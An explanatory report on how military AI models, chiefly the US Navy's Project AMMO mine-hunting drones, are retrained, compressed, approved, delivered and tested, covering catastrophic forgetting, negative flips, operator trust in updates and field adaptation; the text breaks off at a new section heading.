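Before labelled pictures of a new mine can help a mine-hunting drone, the developer has to train a new version of the drone's software on them and shrink it to fit the onboard computer. A security official has to approve the new version, and someone has to load it onto the drone, which may be at sea. This used to take the US Navy six months or more, and most of that time seems to have been spent waiting rather than computing.

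Project AMMO was meant to shorten the wait for updated models. In 2022 the Navy and DIU signed prototype agreements with five companies, selected from 30 proposals according to Domino Data Lab (2024). Domino runs the shared platform that connects the others' tools. Latent AI fits models to the onboard computers, Fiddler AI and Arize AI monitor them, and Weights & Biases sells software for recording training runs. Other developers, such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, build the recognition models, ExecutiveBiz reports.

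### What starts an update

The simplest trigger for retraining is a fixed date. A programme office that retrains every six months can book labellers and test ranges in advance. But if a new type of mine appears at a random moment, work on it begins three months later on average, and in a year with few new threats the office pays for updates that change little.

A drift alarm can start retraining sooner. How quickly the retraining proceeds then depends on the manual check that should follow the alarm, and checking recall takes much longer than checking precision.

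The navy can also retrain the model in response to news, such as a report of a new enemy mine or an order to sail to another sea. This could be the fastest trigger, because the navy doesn't have to wait for the model to fail. However, there may be no sonar images of the new mine or seabed to train on. A planned move is still a good reason to begin at once, if only by sending a survey vehicle ahead to collect some. Retraining on a fixed date is useful mainly as a backstop, in case nobody has checked the model for a year.

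### Full retraining or fine-tuning

Suppose the developer has 49,500 old sonar images and 500 new ones. Full retraining starts from scratch, or from a general vision model, and uses all 50,000 images. Forty passes, the number Moore and colleagues used, means processing 2 million images. Fine-tuning starts from the model in service. Ten passes through the 500 new images and 2,000 old ones means processing 25,000 images, one-eightieth as many.

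This difference may hardly matter in a data centre, because the models are small enough that full retraining should take hours or days. It matters more at a forward base with one computer. Fine-tuning is the only choice if the government holds the model's weights but not the old images.

Full retraining is better than fine-tuning when some of the old labels are wrong. If an army has started moving launchers in civilian trucks, for example, the developer can correct the old labels and train a new model without the wrong ones. A fine-tuned model starts from weights that already contain the mistake, and fine-tuning on 500 new pictures may not remove it. Repeated fine-tuning also makes it hard to trace an error to the data that caused it. Developers can reasonably fine-tune for urgent changes and retrain fully when there is more time.

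Either way, the developer has to decide how much the new images should count. With L<sub>old</sub> and L<sub>new</sub> as the average losses on the two sets, training minimises

L = (1 − w) L<sub>old</sub> + w L<sub>new</sub>

If the developer simply pools the old and new images, 1% of the training images are new. Only about a quarter of 32-image batches then contain a new one, so the model learns little about the new mine. Raising the share of new images to 30% means showing each one 30 times per pass, or 1,200 times in forty passes, and the model may memorise those 500 images instead of learning what the mine looks like. Training only on new images risks making the model forget older mines.

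The best share of new images in the training mix depends on where the drone is going. A drone that will spend a year in the new sea should have a larger share than one that will return home in a month. The developer also has to choose the alarm threshold again, because a score of 0.6 from the new model may not mean what it did from the old one. Choosing the threshold takes labelled images kept separate from the training set, so a shortage of labels slows the work more than a shortage of computers does.

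### Version records and the General Atomics pipeline

When a drone misses a mine, the developer needs to know which version of the model it was running and what data that version was trained on. For each version, the developer should keep a record that identifies the weights, training images and labels, settings, test results and detection threshold. The record should also include a checksum, a short code computed from the model file that changes if even one bit of the file changes.

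*Rapid Retraining Architecture for Deploying AI/ML at the Speed of Relevance* (Chen, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how the drone maker General Atomics automated this work. The company's system recognises objects at sea from an aircraft and draws boxes around them for an operator. Under the old process, developers saved results in their own folders and did not consistently track the model's weights after release, so it could be hard to tell which weights a crew was using. The new pipeline stores results in one place and saves more than 40 metrics and settings per model, up from 15.

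The paper's main results are a 75% reduction in the time needed to run the pipeline and a 10% increase in accuracy. The 75% covers only the time a user spends operating the pipeline, so the percentage saved across the whole process would be smaller. The researchers listed the keystrokes, mouse movements and short mental steps that an experienced user needs to prepare, train and release one model, and added up standard times for each. The total fell from 222.3 seconds to 54.0. They left out labelling, computing time and the thinking that goes into designing an experiment, because they assumed these would be the same under both processes.

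Automation saves just under three minutes per model, or about 0.03% of a six-day update. The saving grows when developers try several settings. By the paper's formula, five experiments take about 11 minutes of hands-on work under the old process, but only some extra typing under the automated one.

The accuracy of the system in use rose by about 10.6% between October 2022 and May 2023, while the training set grew by about 11%. The paper gives both figures as percentage increases and omits the starting accuracy. Nobody ran the old process on the same new images, so the extra data may explain the whole gain. Chen and colleagues argue that the team could not have kept up with the incoming data by hand. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. If they are right, the pipeline helped cause the improvement. The pipeline's better records are probably a more dependable benefit than the accuracy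 gain.

### Fitting the model to a small computer

Models for onboard computers are usually weaker than laboratory models. The best object detectors for such devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). A small drone has little power and cooling, so the developer has to choose a small model, compress a larger one or do both.

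The usual method of compression is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Suppose a model's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and the developer replaces 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones. Each weight is rounded to the nearest of 255 evenly spaced values, about 0.004 apart, so 0.1234 becomes roughly 0.122. The largest model in Moore and colleagues' comparison, with 303 million weights, would shrink from about 1.2 gigabytes to 0.3. Pruning goes further by removing weights that contribute little.

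Compressing a model introduces tiny rounding errors that together can push a faint mine's score below the threshold. Developers should therefore test the compressed model on the kind of chip it will run on, rather than rely on results from the original.

For the Navy project, Latent AI reports that its software made models run four times as fast and use 20% less power, but it doesn't report the effect on accuracy. The speed of this step depends largely on how many kinds of hardware the model must run on. A fleet with three different onboard computers may need three compiled versions of each update, and each version needs its own test.

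### Getting security approval

Before new software runs on a US military network, an official normally has to accept its security risks, a step called accreditation. If every new set of weights counts as new software, the developer has to wait for accreditation again with each update. A programme can avoid much of this waiting by having the official approve the pipeline and its built-in checks, so that new weights that pass need no separate decision.

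Project AMMO's platform runs in a commercial cloud that the Pentagon has cleared for sensitive unclassified work. Three contractor teams share it, and each can open only its own data. Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) says that the project met strict accreditation requirements, but not how long approval took or whether the company's six-day figures include it. The omission matters because a developer can speed up training by buying more computers but has little control over how long officials take to grant approval.

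### Reaching a vehicle at sea

Operators of the Navy's Lionfish underwater drone used to take the software out of the vehicle and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later, according to Doug Beck, then director of DIU (Taylor (2024), in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*). Domino adds that software updates had to wait for hardware maintenance. By 2024 the Navy could send new models to drones remotely when they surfaced, without taking them out of the water, officials told Bloomberg.

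An underwater vehicle can receive an update much faster if it surfaces. A compressed model of 0.3 gigabytes would take more than five days to arrive over an acoustic link carrying 5 kilobits a second. A radio link of 1 megabit a second would deliver it in about 40 minutes, which is still a long time to stay on the surface near an enemy coast. If the developer has fine-tuned only a million additional weights and the vehicle already holds the rest, the update is about 2 megabytes and takes 16 seconds by radio.

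The link may fail during the transfer, so the vehicle should keep its old model and switch only after it has received the whole new file and verified the checksum. It should also finish its current search before switching. Otherwise, one version will have searched half of a shipping lane and another version the rest, and the analyst will need to know which version searched each half.

Some vehicles will miss the update. GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’* reports that the Navy had received more than 90 MK 18 Mod 2 underwater drones, so several versions of the model could easily be in use at once. Attack drones may also sit in boxes for months with their factory-installed model, and a unit under fire has little time to connect each one to a laptop.

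### How much faster Project AMMO became

The public figures for Project AMMO differ because they cover different steps and dates.

| Source | Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck, April 2024, in Taylor | Software update | 6 months | 1–2 weeks, or 6 days in one exercise |
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Deployment | 6 months | 2 weeks |
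| Navy project leader, 2024, in Bloomberg | Deployment | 6 months | Under a week |
| Domino Data Lab, August 2026 | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab, August 2026 | Deployment | 6 months | 6 days |

DIU reports a 97% cut in update time during a naval exercise in fall 2023. Crews collected sensor data, developers trained new models against a wider range of threats, and operators received the updated models. A 97% cut from six months would leave five or six days, which is consistent with Beck's figure of six days for an exercise with the Australians. Latent AI also reports a 97% cut, but it claims an 18-fold reduction as well, which would leave about ten days.

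Beck's range of one to two weeks is probably a better guide to ordinary work than the six days, because engineers in an exercise know when the data will arrive and have nothing more urgent to do. Domino's latest figures also add up to 12 days rather than six if deployment starts only after retraining ends. None of the sources defines when the measured period starts and ends or gives separate times for labelling and testing. The improvement is still large on any of these figures.

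Beck said the change was "based on artificial intelligence", but his description suggests that it came mostly from better logistics, because the Navy stopped mailing software and no longer tied updates to hardware maintenance.

Officials told Bloomberg that the AI effort had halved the time needed to search the sea floor, and that missions needed ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter. These are real benefits, but they come from having software review the images, and the figures don't show whether the drones now find more mines. The Navy has not published recall or false alarm rates from before and after the updates. It may have good reason to keep them secret, since an enemy could use them to choose its mines.

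The Pentagon does set such targets elsewhere. In a separate call for proposals on finding seabed mines, the Defense Innovation Unit prefers a classification probability of at least 60% and a false alarm probability of no more than 40%.

### The Hormuz contract

In late April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its role in Project AMMO. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026), a Reuters report in Military Times, links the award to the hunt for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The software combines data from side-scan sonar and cameras, and lets the Navy monitor its models, find failures and send out corrections. The contract's ceiling is about six times the $16.5 million award that Domino received in 2025, when the project was already expanding beyond mines (Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025)).

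Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in Hormuz in a week instead of a year. His example was hypothetical, and a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment. The claim is believable if the Navy already has labelled sonar images of Iranian mines, or can quickly collect them by laying replica mines on a similar seabed. Otherwise, someone would have to collect the images before retraining could start, possibly in mined water. There are no public figures on how the updated models have performed in the strait.

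### Adapting models with units in the field

The US Army is trying to involve front-line units more directly. In October 2026 it said that its C5ISR Center, a research organisation for sensors and communications, had worked with an operational unit to adapt target-recognition software for new drone missions. Soldiers tried the software and told the engineers what worked. The next step is a live flight test in Arizona, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. The Army hasn't said how long updates take, how accurate the software is, or whether anyone retrained the model at the unit or in a laboratory.

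Retraining on site needs computers as well as soldiers' comments. A special operations command in the Pacific is planning small computing centres that would each support a battalion. They would run smaller models and send data back to the cloud while the connection lasts (Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI*). Such hardware could probably handle the 25,000-image fine-tuning job described above.

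Testing would be harder if each battalion fine-tuned its own copy of the model. With ten battalions, the Army would soon have ten different models to test, each trained on a few hundred local pictures that one tired analyst may have labelled. It would be safer for units to send in their labelled images when they have a connection, and to use a locally tuned model only until a central team has tested a common one. That takes time, and a unit that is cut off for a month may reasonably decide not to wait.

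### How often to retrain

Retraining too rarely leaves a model out of date, while each update costs money, takes up testers and may introduce new faults. A simple calculation shows how these costs trade off. Let T be the number of days between updates and D the delay in days between collecting the data and installing the model. The data behind the model in service are then D + T/2 days old on average. If an update costs C, and each day of age adds a to the daily cost of errors, the average cost per day is

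C/T + a (D + T/2)

It is lowest when

T = √(2C/a)

Suppose an update takes the same resources as 180 dives, and each day of age adds 0.1 unnecessary dives a day across the fleet. The best interval between updates is then 60 days. With a delay of 180 days, updates and unnecessary dives together use the equivalent of 24 dives a day. Cutting the delay to six days reduces that total to 6.6 without changing how often the navy updates. The strongest argument for projects like AMMO is that a faster pipeline helps even if the navy uses it only six times a year.

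Reducing the cost of an update, C, justifies updating more often, but the best interval varies only with the square root of C. If C falls by three-quarters, the interval halves, from 60 days to 30. C should also include the expected cost of a bad update. If one update in 50 has a fault that costs as much as 2,000 dives, C rises by 40 dives and the best interval lengthens from 60 days to about 66.

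The formula assumes that performance declines steadily, which is often wrong. When a fleet moves to another sea, the model may become much worse in a day and then stay at that level for months. The navy should update the model before the move and then leave it alone until a check shows that it needs another update. A shorter interval may make sense if an enemy changes its mines after each update and developers can get pictures of the new ones. It's also hard to express the harm from a missed mine as a number of dives, because the mine may sink a ship.

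The need to measure performance also limits how often a navy can usefully update its model. Distinguishing a recall of 0.90 from one of 0.80 takes about 69 verified mines. A navy that updates every week will usually replace each version before finding enough mines to evaluate it, and could continue for a year without knowing whether the updates helped.

The Navy's AI strategy of July 2026 nevertheless makes speed its main measure. According to Domino, it tracks "mean time to effect", the time from collecting raw data to achieving an operational result. A programme judged only on that number would have a reason to shorten testing. The Navy could counter this by also reporting each new version's recall on a fixed set of dummy mines, even if the results stayed classified.

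## What an update can break

A new version of a model can do better on a test set overall but worse on the cases that matter most. Retraining may erase something the old version had learned, or fix some mistakes while introducing others. Operators and other software have also adjusted to the old version, so the change can lead to errors.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network uses the same weights for many of the things it has learned. The weights that help a sonar model recognise an old type of mine also help it recognise a new one, so training on the new type alone can make the model worse at recognising the old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

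The training rule shows when it happens. One step on new data moves the weights by −λ∇L<sub>new</sub>, so the loss on the old data changes by about

ΔL<sub>old</sub> ≈ −λ (∇L<sub>old</sub> · ∇L<sub>new</sub>)

If the product in brackets is positive, the same change in the weights reduces both losses. If it is negative, the step makes the model worse on old data. When the training set contains no old images, later steps don't train the model to recover its performance on them.

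The simplest defence is replay, mixing old images in with the new ones. Replaying a sample of the old images takes less computing than replaying the full collection, but the sample has to cover rare classes. If an archive of 49,500 sonar images holds 25 pictures of an uncommon mine, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about one of them, so the developer should choose the sample class by class.

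A developer who can't keep the old images can instead penalise changes to important weights:

L = L<sub>new</sub> + μ Σ F<sub>i</sub> (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub><sup>old</sup>)²

Here μ sets the strength of the penalty, and F<sub>i</sub> measures how much the old task depends on weight i. The developer has to calculate F<sub>i</sub> while the old images are still available. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both zero, and its loss on the old task is 100a² + b². The new task only requires that a + b = 2. Ordinary training moves both weights to 1, which raises the old loss to 101. Moving a to about 0.02 and b to about 1.98 solves the new task just as well and raises the old loss to only about 4.

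Separate modules avoid overwriting altogether. The developer freezes the old weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Switching these off restores the old model exactly. This suits a mine-hunting crew that knows which sea it is in and can load the matching module. It works less well for a drone that meets old and new vehicles on the same flight, because something has to choose the right module for each image.

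How much of the old performance these defences preserve depends on how far the new data differ from the old. A developer can measure any drop in performance by running the old and new versions on the same old test images.

### Better on average, worse on ambulances

A model can also get worse at some cases within the task it was retrained for. *FlipGuard* (2024) distinguishes this from forgetting, which concerns earlier tasks. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all tested cases that are negative flips.

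Suppose an old model classifies 900 of 1,000 vehicle images correctly. The new version corrects 60 of the old model's mistakes but misclassifies 30 images that the old model got right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, with a negative flip rate of 3%. All 30 negative flips are among 50 images of medical vehicles, and none of the 60 corrections are.

| | Images | Old version correct | New version correct |
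|---|---|---|---|
| Medical vehicles | 50 | 45 | 15 |
| Other vehicles | 950 | 855 | 915 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 930 |

After the update, accuracy on medical vehicles falls from 90% to 30%. If a mistake about an ambulance does more than twice as much harm as a mistake about another vehicle, the update makes the system worse. Overall accuracy does not show this, so acceptance tests need to report results separately for each important class.

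Flips can cluster like this when developers add a class. If an army has begun hiding launchers in white trucks, a developer might add a "disguised launcher" class. Ambulances are the vehicles most easily confused with it. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that each added class reduces the margin between neighbouring classes, so a small shift in the boundary can turn even a confident correct answer into a wrong one.

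Negative flips happen even when the task and data stay the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on a standard set of photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no gain in accuracy. This happens because training can end at any of many sets of weights that are about equally good on average, and each set fails on different images.

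Small improvements are not necessarily safe. *MUSCLE* (2024) measured updates of language models and found more negative flips when the overall gain was smaller, with rates above 60% in the worst cases. The highest rates are hard to compare with those for image classifiers because some tasks used a continuous score, where any small drop could count as a flip.

### Operators who trusted the old version

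People who work with a model learn where it fails. An analyst may know that the model is reliable on trucks in the open but poor on anything under netting, and check its output accordingly. An update can make that knowledge wrong without anyone telling the analyst.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game. Workers recruited online had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also have the answer computed for them, which was always right but earned nothing. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so players couldn't learn the task itself, only which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

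Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. A player who accepted all of its advice would earn nothing on average, while one who knew exactly where it failed would earn 3.2 cents per object. After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was 85% accurate. Some players got a new version that made no new kinds of error, and they did better than they would have without an update. Others got one that failed on some objects the old version had got right, and they did worse than players who kept the less accurate Marvin.

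Each time a player trusts advice that used to be right and is now wrong, the player loses 16 cents instead of gaining 4. If this happens on 5% of objects, average earnings drop from 3.2 cents to 2.2, even though Marvin's advice has improved overall. The experiment used a large penalty to imitate high-stakes work, and the effect would be smaller with a lower one.

Scores stabilised again once players had learned the new pattern of errors. Hatherley (2025) warns in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that this period of relearning is a safety risk. It would probably last longer in a navy, because players saw the result of every decision immediately, while a sonar analyst may wait weeks to hear what a diver found. If the navy updates its models every six days, the analyst might never learn one model's errors before the next update.

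Later experiments have tested related questions but have not repeated this one. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) kept an AI's recommendations the same across an update and changed only its explanations. People judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default. The new explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the advice, but on the loan task, where people had some prior knowledge, they changed how much people said they trusted the AI. A survey of operators' trust may therefore be a poor guide to how they use a new version.

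People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat had 280 people correct a software agent moving through a simple grid, then choose between its old and updated versions. The researchers had warned most of them that updates could do harm. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw both versions on the grid where they had given their corrections chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw the grid on which the two versions' scores differed most chose the better version 72.7% of the time.

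A military demonstration on the images that prompted the retraining could mislead in the same way, because the new version is most likely to get those images right. It would be better to show crews the 30 ambulances that the new version gets wrong, but finding them requires labelled images of ambulances.

Some operators make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that has improved. *Most people don't trust automation*, a researcher's account of an experiment, describes how people who have learned to disregard faulty automation check it less and less. Without feedback on its performance, they may never find out that it has improved. A crew that switched off a model's alarms in rocky water may need proof that the new version works there.

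### Training the new version to keep old successes

Developers can measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the vehicle example, compatibility is 97% overall (870 of 900) but only 33% for medical vehicles (15 of 45).

Ordinary retraining does nothing to preserve the old model's correct answers. Bansal and colleagues trained an old model to predict hospital deaths from 200 cases and a new one from 5,000. The new model ranked patients better, but one version of it kept only 40% of the old model's correct answers. They then added a second term to the loss that penalizes mistakes more heavily on cases the old model got right. This improved compatibility on three datasets, and the initial gains came with little loss of accuracy.

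Yan and colleagues tried the same remedy on large image classifiers. It cut the negative flip rate only from 6.4% to 5.7% on one set of photographs, and raised the rate from 7.8% to 11.1% on another. Training the new model to match the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images the old one had classified correctly, worked much better. This cut the rate on the first set to 2.4% and raised the overall error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

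Bansal and colleagues had found imitation the worse of the two methods, probably because their old model was trained on only 200 cases and was a poor one to copy. In the later study, the old and new models were equally accurate. Most military updates probably resemble the later study, because a developer usually updates a model that already works fairly well with some new images. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) proposes a simpler method for text classifiers that blends the old and new weights.

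Each method limits how much the new version can change, so protecting the old classes may leave the model poor at recognising the new class that the update was meant to add. The methods also preserve any old answer that has since become wrong, unless the developer corrects its label first.

Another option is to keep both versions and send doubtful cases to the old one. This requires predicting which cases will flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined possible predictors for language models, including the new version's confidence and how far the two versions' outputs differ, and found none that worked in every setting.

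### Alarm thresholds and other software

An update can change a model's scores even if it ranks every contact in the same order as before. Suppose the new training set has half as many mines per rock as the old one. If both versions are well calibrated to their own training data, the new version gives each contact half the odds of being a mine. A contact that scored 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, now scores 0.67, or odds of 2 to 1. If the alarm threshold stays at 0.80, contacts that scored between 0.80 and 0.89 under the old version no longer raise an alarm. Average precision depends only on the ranking, so a developer who checks nothing else will miss the change.

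Adding a new source of data can also push cases that lack it down the ranking. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied 78,475 visits to a hospital's emergency department. They compared a model retrained on its old inputs with an update that also used laboratory results, which only some patients had after three hours. Each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk of admission. The update caught more of the admitted patients overall, but it caught only 4.2% of those without laboratory results, while the retrained model caught 18.8%. At a second hospital the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

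The same could happen in a fleet where only some drones carry a thermal camera. Vehicles seen in both kinds of image might fill the top of the analysts' list and push off a launcher filmed only by an ordinary camera. The remedy from the hospital study might help here too. Siddappa and colleagues gave the two groups of patients separate alert thresholds, which restored most or all of the lost detections with almost no downside.

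Other programs may depend on details of a model's output that nobody thought to test. *Zeno* (2023), which includes interviews with 18 people who develop AI systems, describes a team that needed a speech-recognition service to detect filler words such as "um". Google's service stopped detecting them after an update, so the team switched to Amazon's. If an update adds a new class of object, a military program that maps detections might have no symbol for that class and leave those objects off the map.

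Small changes can also grow as they pass from one program to the next. Suppose a tracking program reports a vehicle only if the model detects it in three consecutive video frames. If the model detects the vehicle in 90% of frames and its misses are independent, the tracker reports it 73% of the time. If an update lowers the model's detection rate to 85% in exchange for fewer false alarms, the tracker's rate falls to 61%. Yan and colleagues say companies update trained models only sporadically because an update might break later stages of processing.

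### Models that learn in the field

In online learning, all of these changes can happen during a mission, without a release where testers could catch them. The most studied form for cameras is test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts its weights using the unlabelled images it receives. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods.

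The model has no correct answers to learn from, so it must generate its own training signal. Some methods change the weights to make the model more confident in its answers. Others train on its answers as if they were correct labels, and these are called pseudo-labels. To save computing time, many methods update the model only once per batch of images and change only a small part of it, such as the layers that rescale its internal values.

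A simplified example shows how rescaling can help. Suppose a sonar model reduces each contact to one number and reports a mine if the number is above zero. The numbers for mines are normally distributed around 1 and those for rocks around −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and half of the training contacts were mines. A sensor fault then adds 0.8 to every number. The adaptive version of the model subtracts the average number for recent contacts from each new number. In training, that average was zero.

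| Situation | Share of rocks reported as mines |
|---|---|
| No fault | 2% |
| Fault, frozen model | 34% |
| Fault, adaptive model, half of contacts are mines | 2% |
| Fault, adaptive model, 1% of contacts are mines | 48% |

The correction works perfectly when mines are as common as they were in training. When mines are rare, nearly all recent contacts are rocks, so subtracting the average puts the typical rock very close to the threshold. The model then does worse than if it had not been updated. A navy would more often face the conditions in the last row than those in the third.

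Pseudo-labels add another danger, which Maharana and colleagues call error accumulation. If the model labels an inflatable decoy a tank and trains on that label, it becomes more confident that such decoys are tanks, and its next pseudo-label is more likely to be wrong. If each update raised the error rate by 1% of its current value, the rate would double in 70 updates, or little more than a minute at one update a second. The model can also forget what it learned before deployment, because it usually has no old images to replay. Some methods limit the damage by periodically resetting some weights to their original values.

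Learning in use works much better when a computer can check the answers. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) let a language model keep training while it worked on a single problem. When the task was to write fast code for a graphics chip, its best program ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. A run cost about $500. Running time provided a reliable score for every attempt, but a drone looking for launchers has no such score. The researchers also wanted only one excellent solution, so it didn't matter if the model became worse at everything else.

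Updates can also make identical units behave differently. Two drones may leave the factory with the same weights, but if one learns over forest and the other over a town, they may soon give different answers for the same picture. Hatherley points out that even the same data can produce different models if it arrives in a different order. A fleet of 20 drones that each update once a minute would produce 600 versions in half an hour. Operators couldn't apply what they had learned about one drone to another, and investigators of a mistaken strike might not be able to recover the weights that caused it.

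The main reason to keep weights frozen is testing, and these problems add to the case. A small onboard computer also has little computing power to spare for training. An enemy who knows that a drone learns from what it sees can stage scenes to mislead it, and a weapon that changes after its legal review raises further legal questions.

The argument for learning in the field is that a release may not arrive in time. Even a six-day update can't help a drone that is already flying and has lost its radio link. Maharana and colleagues note that a frozen model can't recover if conditions change beyond what its developers anticipated. Suppose a new kind of smoke cuts a reconnaissance drone's recall from 90% to 30%. If adaptation is equally likely to raise recall to 70% or lower it to 10%, the average is 40%, so it is worth trying. The argument is much weaker for an armed drone, because a failed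 adaptation could lead it to strike the wrong vehicle.

Adaptation without labels also works less well for new targets than for new conditions. The survey covers only covariate shift, such as the effects of smoke, snow or jamming noise. A new type of launcher needs a label, which unlabeled video can't supply. If the model has no class for the launcher, adaptation may make it more confident in the wrong class.

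A jammed drone has safer ways to adjust. It can carry several tested models and switch to the one that suits the conditions, so it never uses untested weights. If it adapts a model in flight, it can change only a few parameters, within limits that testers have tried, and run the frozen model alongside for comparison. If the two disagree widely, it could return to the frozen version or, if the link allows, ask an operator. Restoring the original weights after each flight would stop errors from building up across missions, but the drone would also lose anything useful it had learned.

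## Testing an updated model before it returns to service

Freezing a model's weights only helps if someone tests each new set of weights before a crew relies on it. Testers usually start with cheap tests on stored images, then run trials with real vehicles and crews, which are slow and expensive but can reveal faults that the image tests can't.

Project Maven tested its models in roughly this order, according to the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023). Its team checked the data, tested each model by itself, tested it again with the surrounding software in a laboratory, and then tried it in live flights. Finally, users had to agree that it worked well enough compared with doing the job without AI. That comparison is reasonable for a first version, but an update can beat the manual method and still be worse than the version it replaces,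 so testers should compare it with that version too.

### From stored images to live trials

A regression test checks that a new version of a model still gets right what the old one got right. The developer keeps a library of important cases, such as mistakes that earlier updates fixed, and runs every new version on it. This takes minutes and can catch both forgetting and negative flips. The National Academies committee considered regression testing necessary whenever a model is retrained, because any update can change performance significantly. However, the library holds only known problems, and developers can keep training until the model passes, so a pass does not show how well the model handles new images.

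Testing an updated model requires an independent test dataset. Developers typically set aside 10 to 30% of their data for testing and can reserve part of it for outside testers, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). This reserved data has the same gaps as the rest of the developer's data, so testers should also collect some images of their own. For example, if none of the flights that collected the developer's images crossed snow, the test images will contain no snow. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) suggests asking developers to predict the model's score before the test. If the actual score is much lower, the model has probably learned quirks of its training images.

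Software can run these tests quickly. The National Academies report that one Maven contractor built a system that tested models on withheld data and cut evaluation from months to hours. But such tools measured only a model's accuracy in isolation, not the performance of the system around it.

Testers should break the results down by terrain and weather as well as by target type. They can also blur the images or add noise step by step and plot how fast errors increase. MIT Lincoln Laboratory prefers a model that degrades slowly, even if it scores slightly worse on clean images. Some checks need no labels. For example, rotating an overhead photograph shouldn't change what the model finds in it, so testers can count how often it does.

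No test can cover every combination of conditions. Ten target types, five kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather make 200 combinations, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the possible combinations for an autonomous system in the billions or trillions. Engineers testing an aircraft wing can use physics to predict how it will behave between test points. No comparable theory exists for neural networks, so a model that works at noon and at dusk may fail in between.

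The next tests include crews. Some should be used to the old version, because Bansal and colleagues found in their game that a more accurate model can make a team perform worse. Testers can give all the crews the same recorded missions, with half using the old version and half the new one, and count the mines each group misses and the vehicles it wrongly approves. With ten crews, this will reveal only large differences.

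Simulation can cover situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems quotes a proposal from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, to simulate thousands of cases and then confirm the extreme ones in the real world. The simulator has to run the actual software with realistic timing. Even then, simulated images may lack some feature of real ones that no person would notice but that affects the model. The National Academies committee hoped that testers would eventually be able to run a short operational test of each important update in a detailed simulation. Two years later, the guidebook said that simulations were not yet ready for testing AI in realistic missions, so for now they are more useful for finding failures than for showing that there are none.

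Live trials add real sensors, vibration and weather, but testers can run only a few, so preparation matters. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes a team preparing to flight-test a drone controlled by a neural network. After the mandatory safety reviews, the team examined how commands and feedback between the people, the software and the aircraft could go wrong. It found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures.

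### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a new version fails in a share p of independent trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers can rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence if this chance is at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Zero failures in n trials therefore puts the failure rate below about 3/n.

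| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for one version | Clean trials for 52 weekly versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,508 |
| 1% | 299 | 15,548 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 155,740 |

Each trial has to be a separate encounter, not another video frame of the same tank. Measuring recall also requires a real or dummy target in each trial, so to show that a model misses fewer than 1% of mines, testers need 299 real or dummy mines, and the model must detect all of them.

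This standard also rejects some good versions. A version that fails on average only once in 1,000 trials has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. Testers can allow one failure if they run 473 trials instead.

Testers can also save effort by stopping early. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) proposes ending a comparison between models as soon as the difference is both statistically and practically significant. In a zero-failure test, stopping early saves work mainly on bad versions. A version that fails 10% of the time takes ten trials on average to produce its first failure, while a good one still has to complete all 299.

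Even after 2,995 trials without a failure, the software's true failure rate could be just under 0.1%. At that rate, it would fail nearly 100 times a month if it examined 100,000 objects monthly.

### Comparing two versions on the same images

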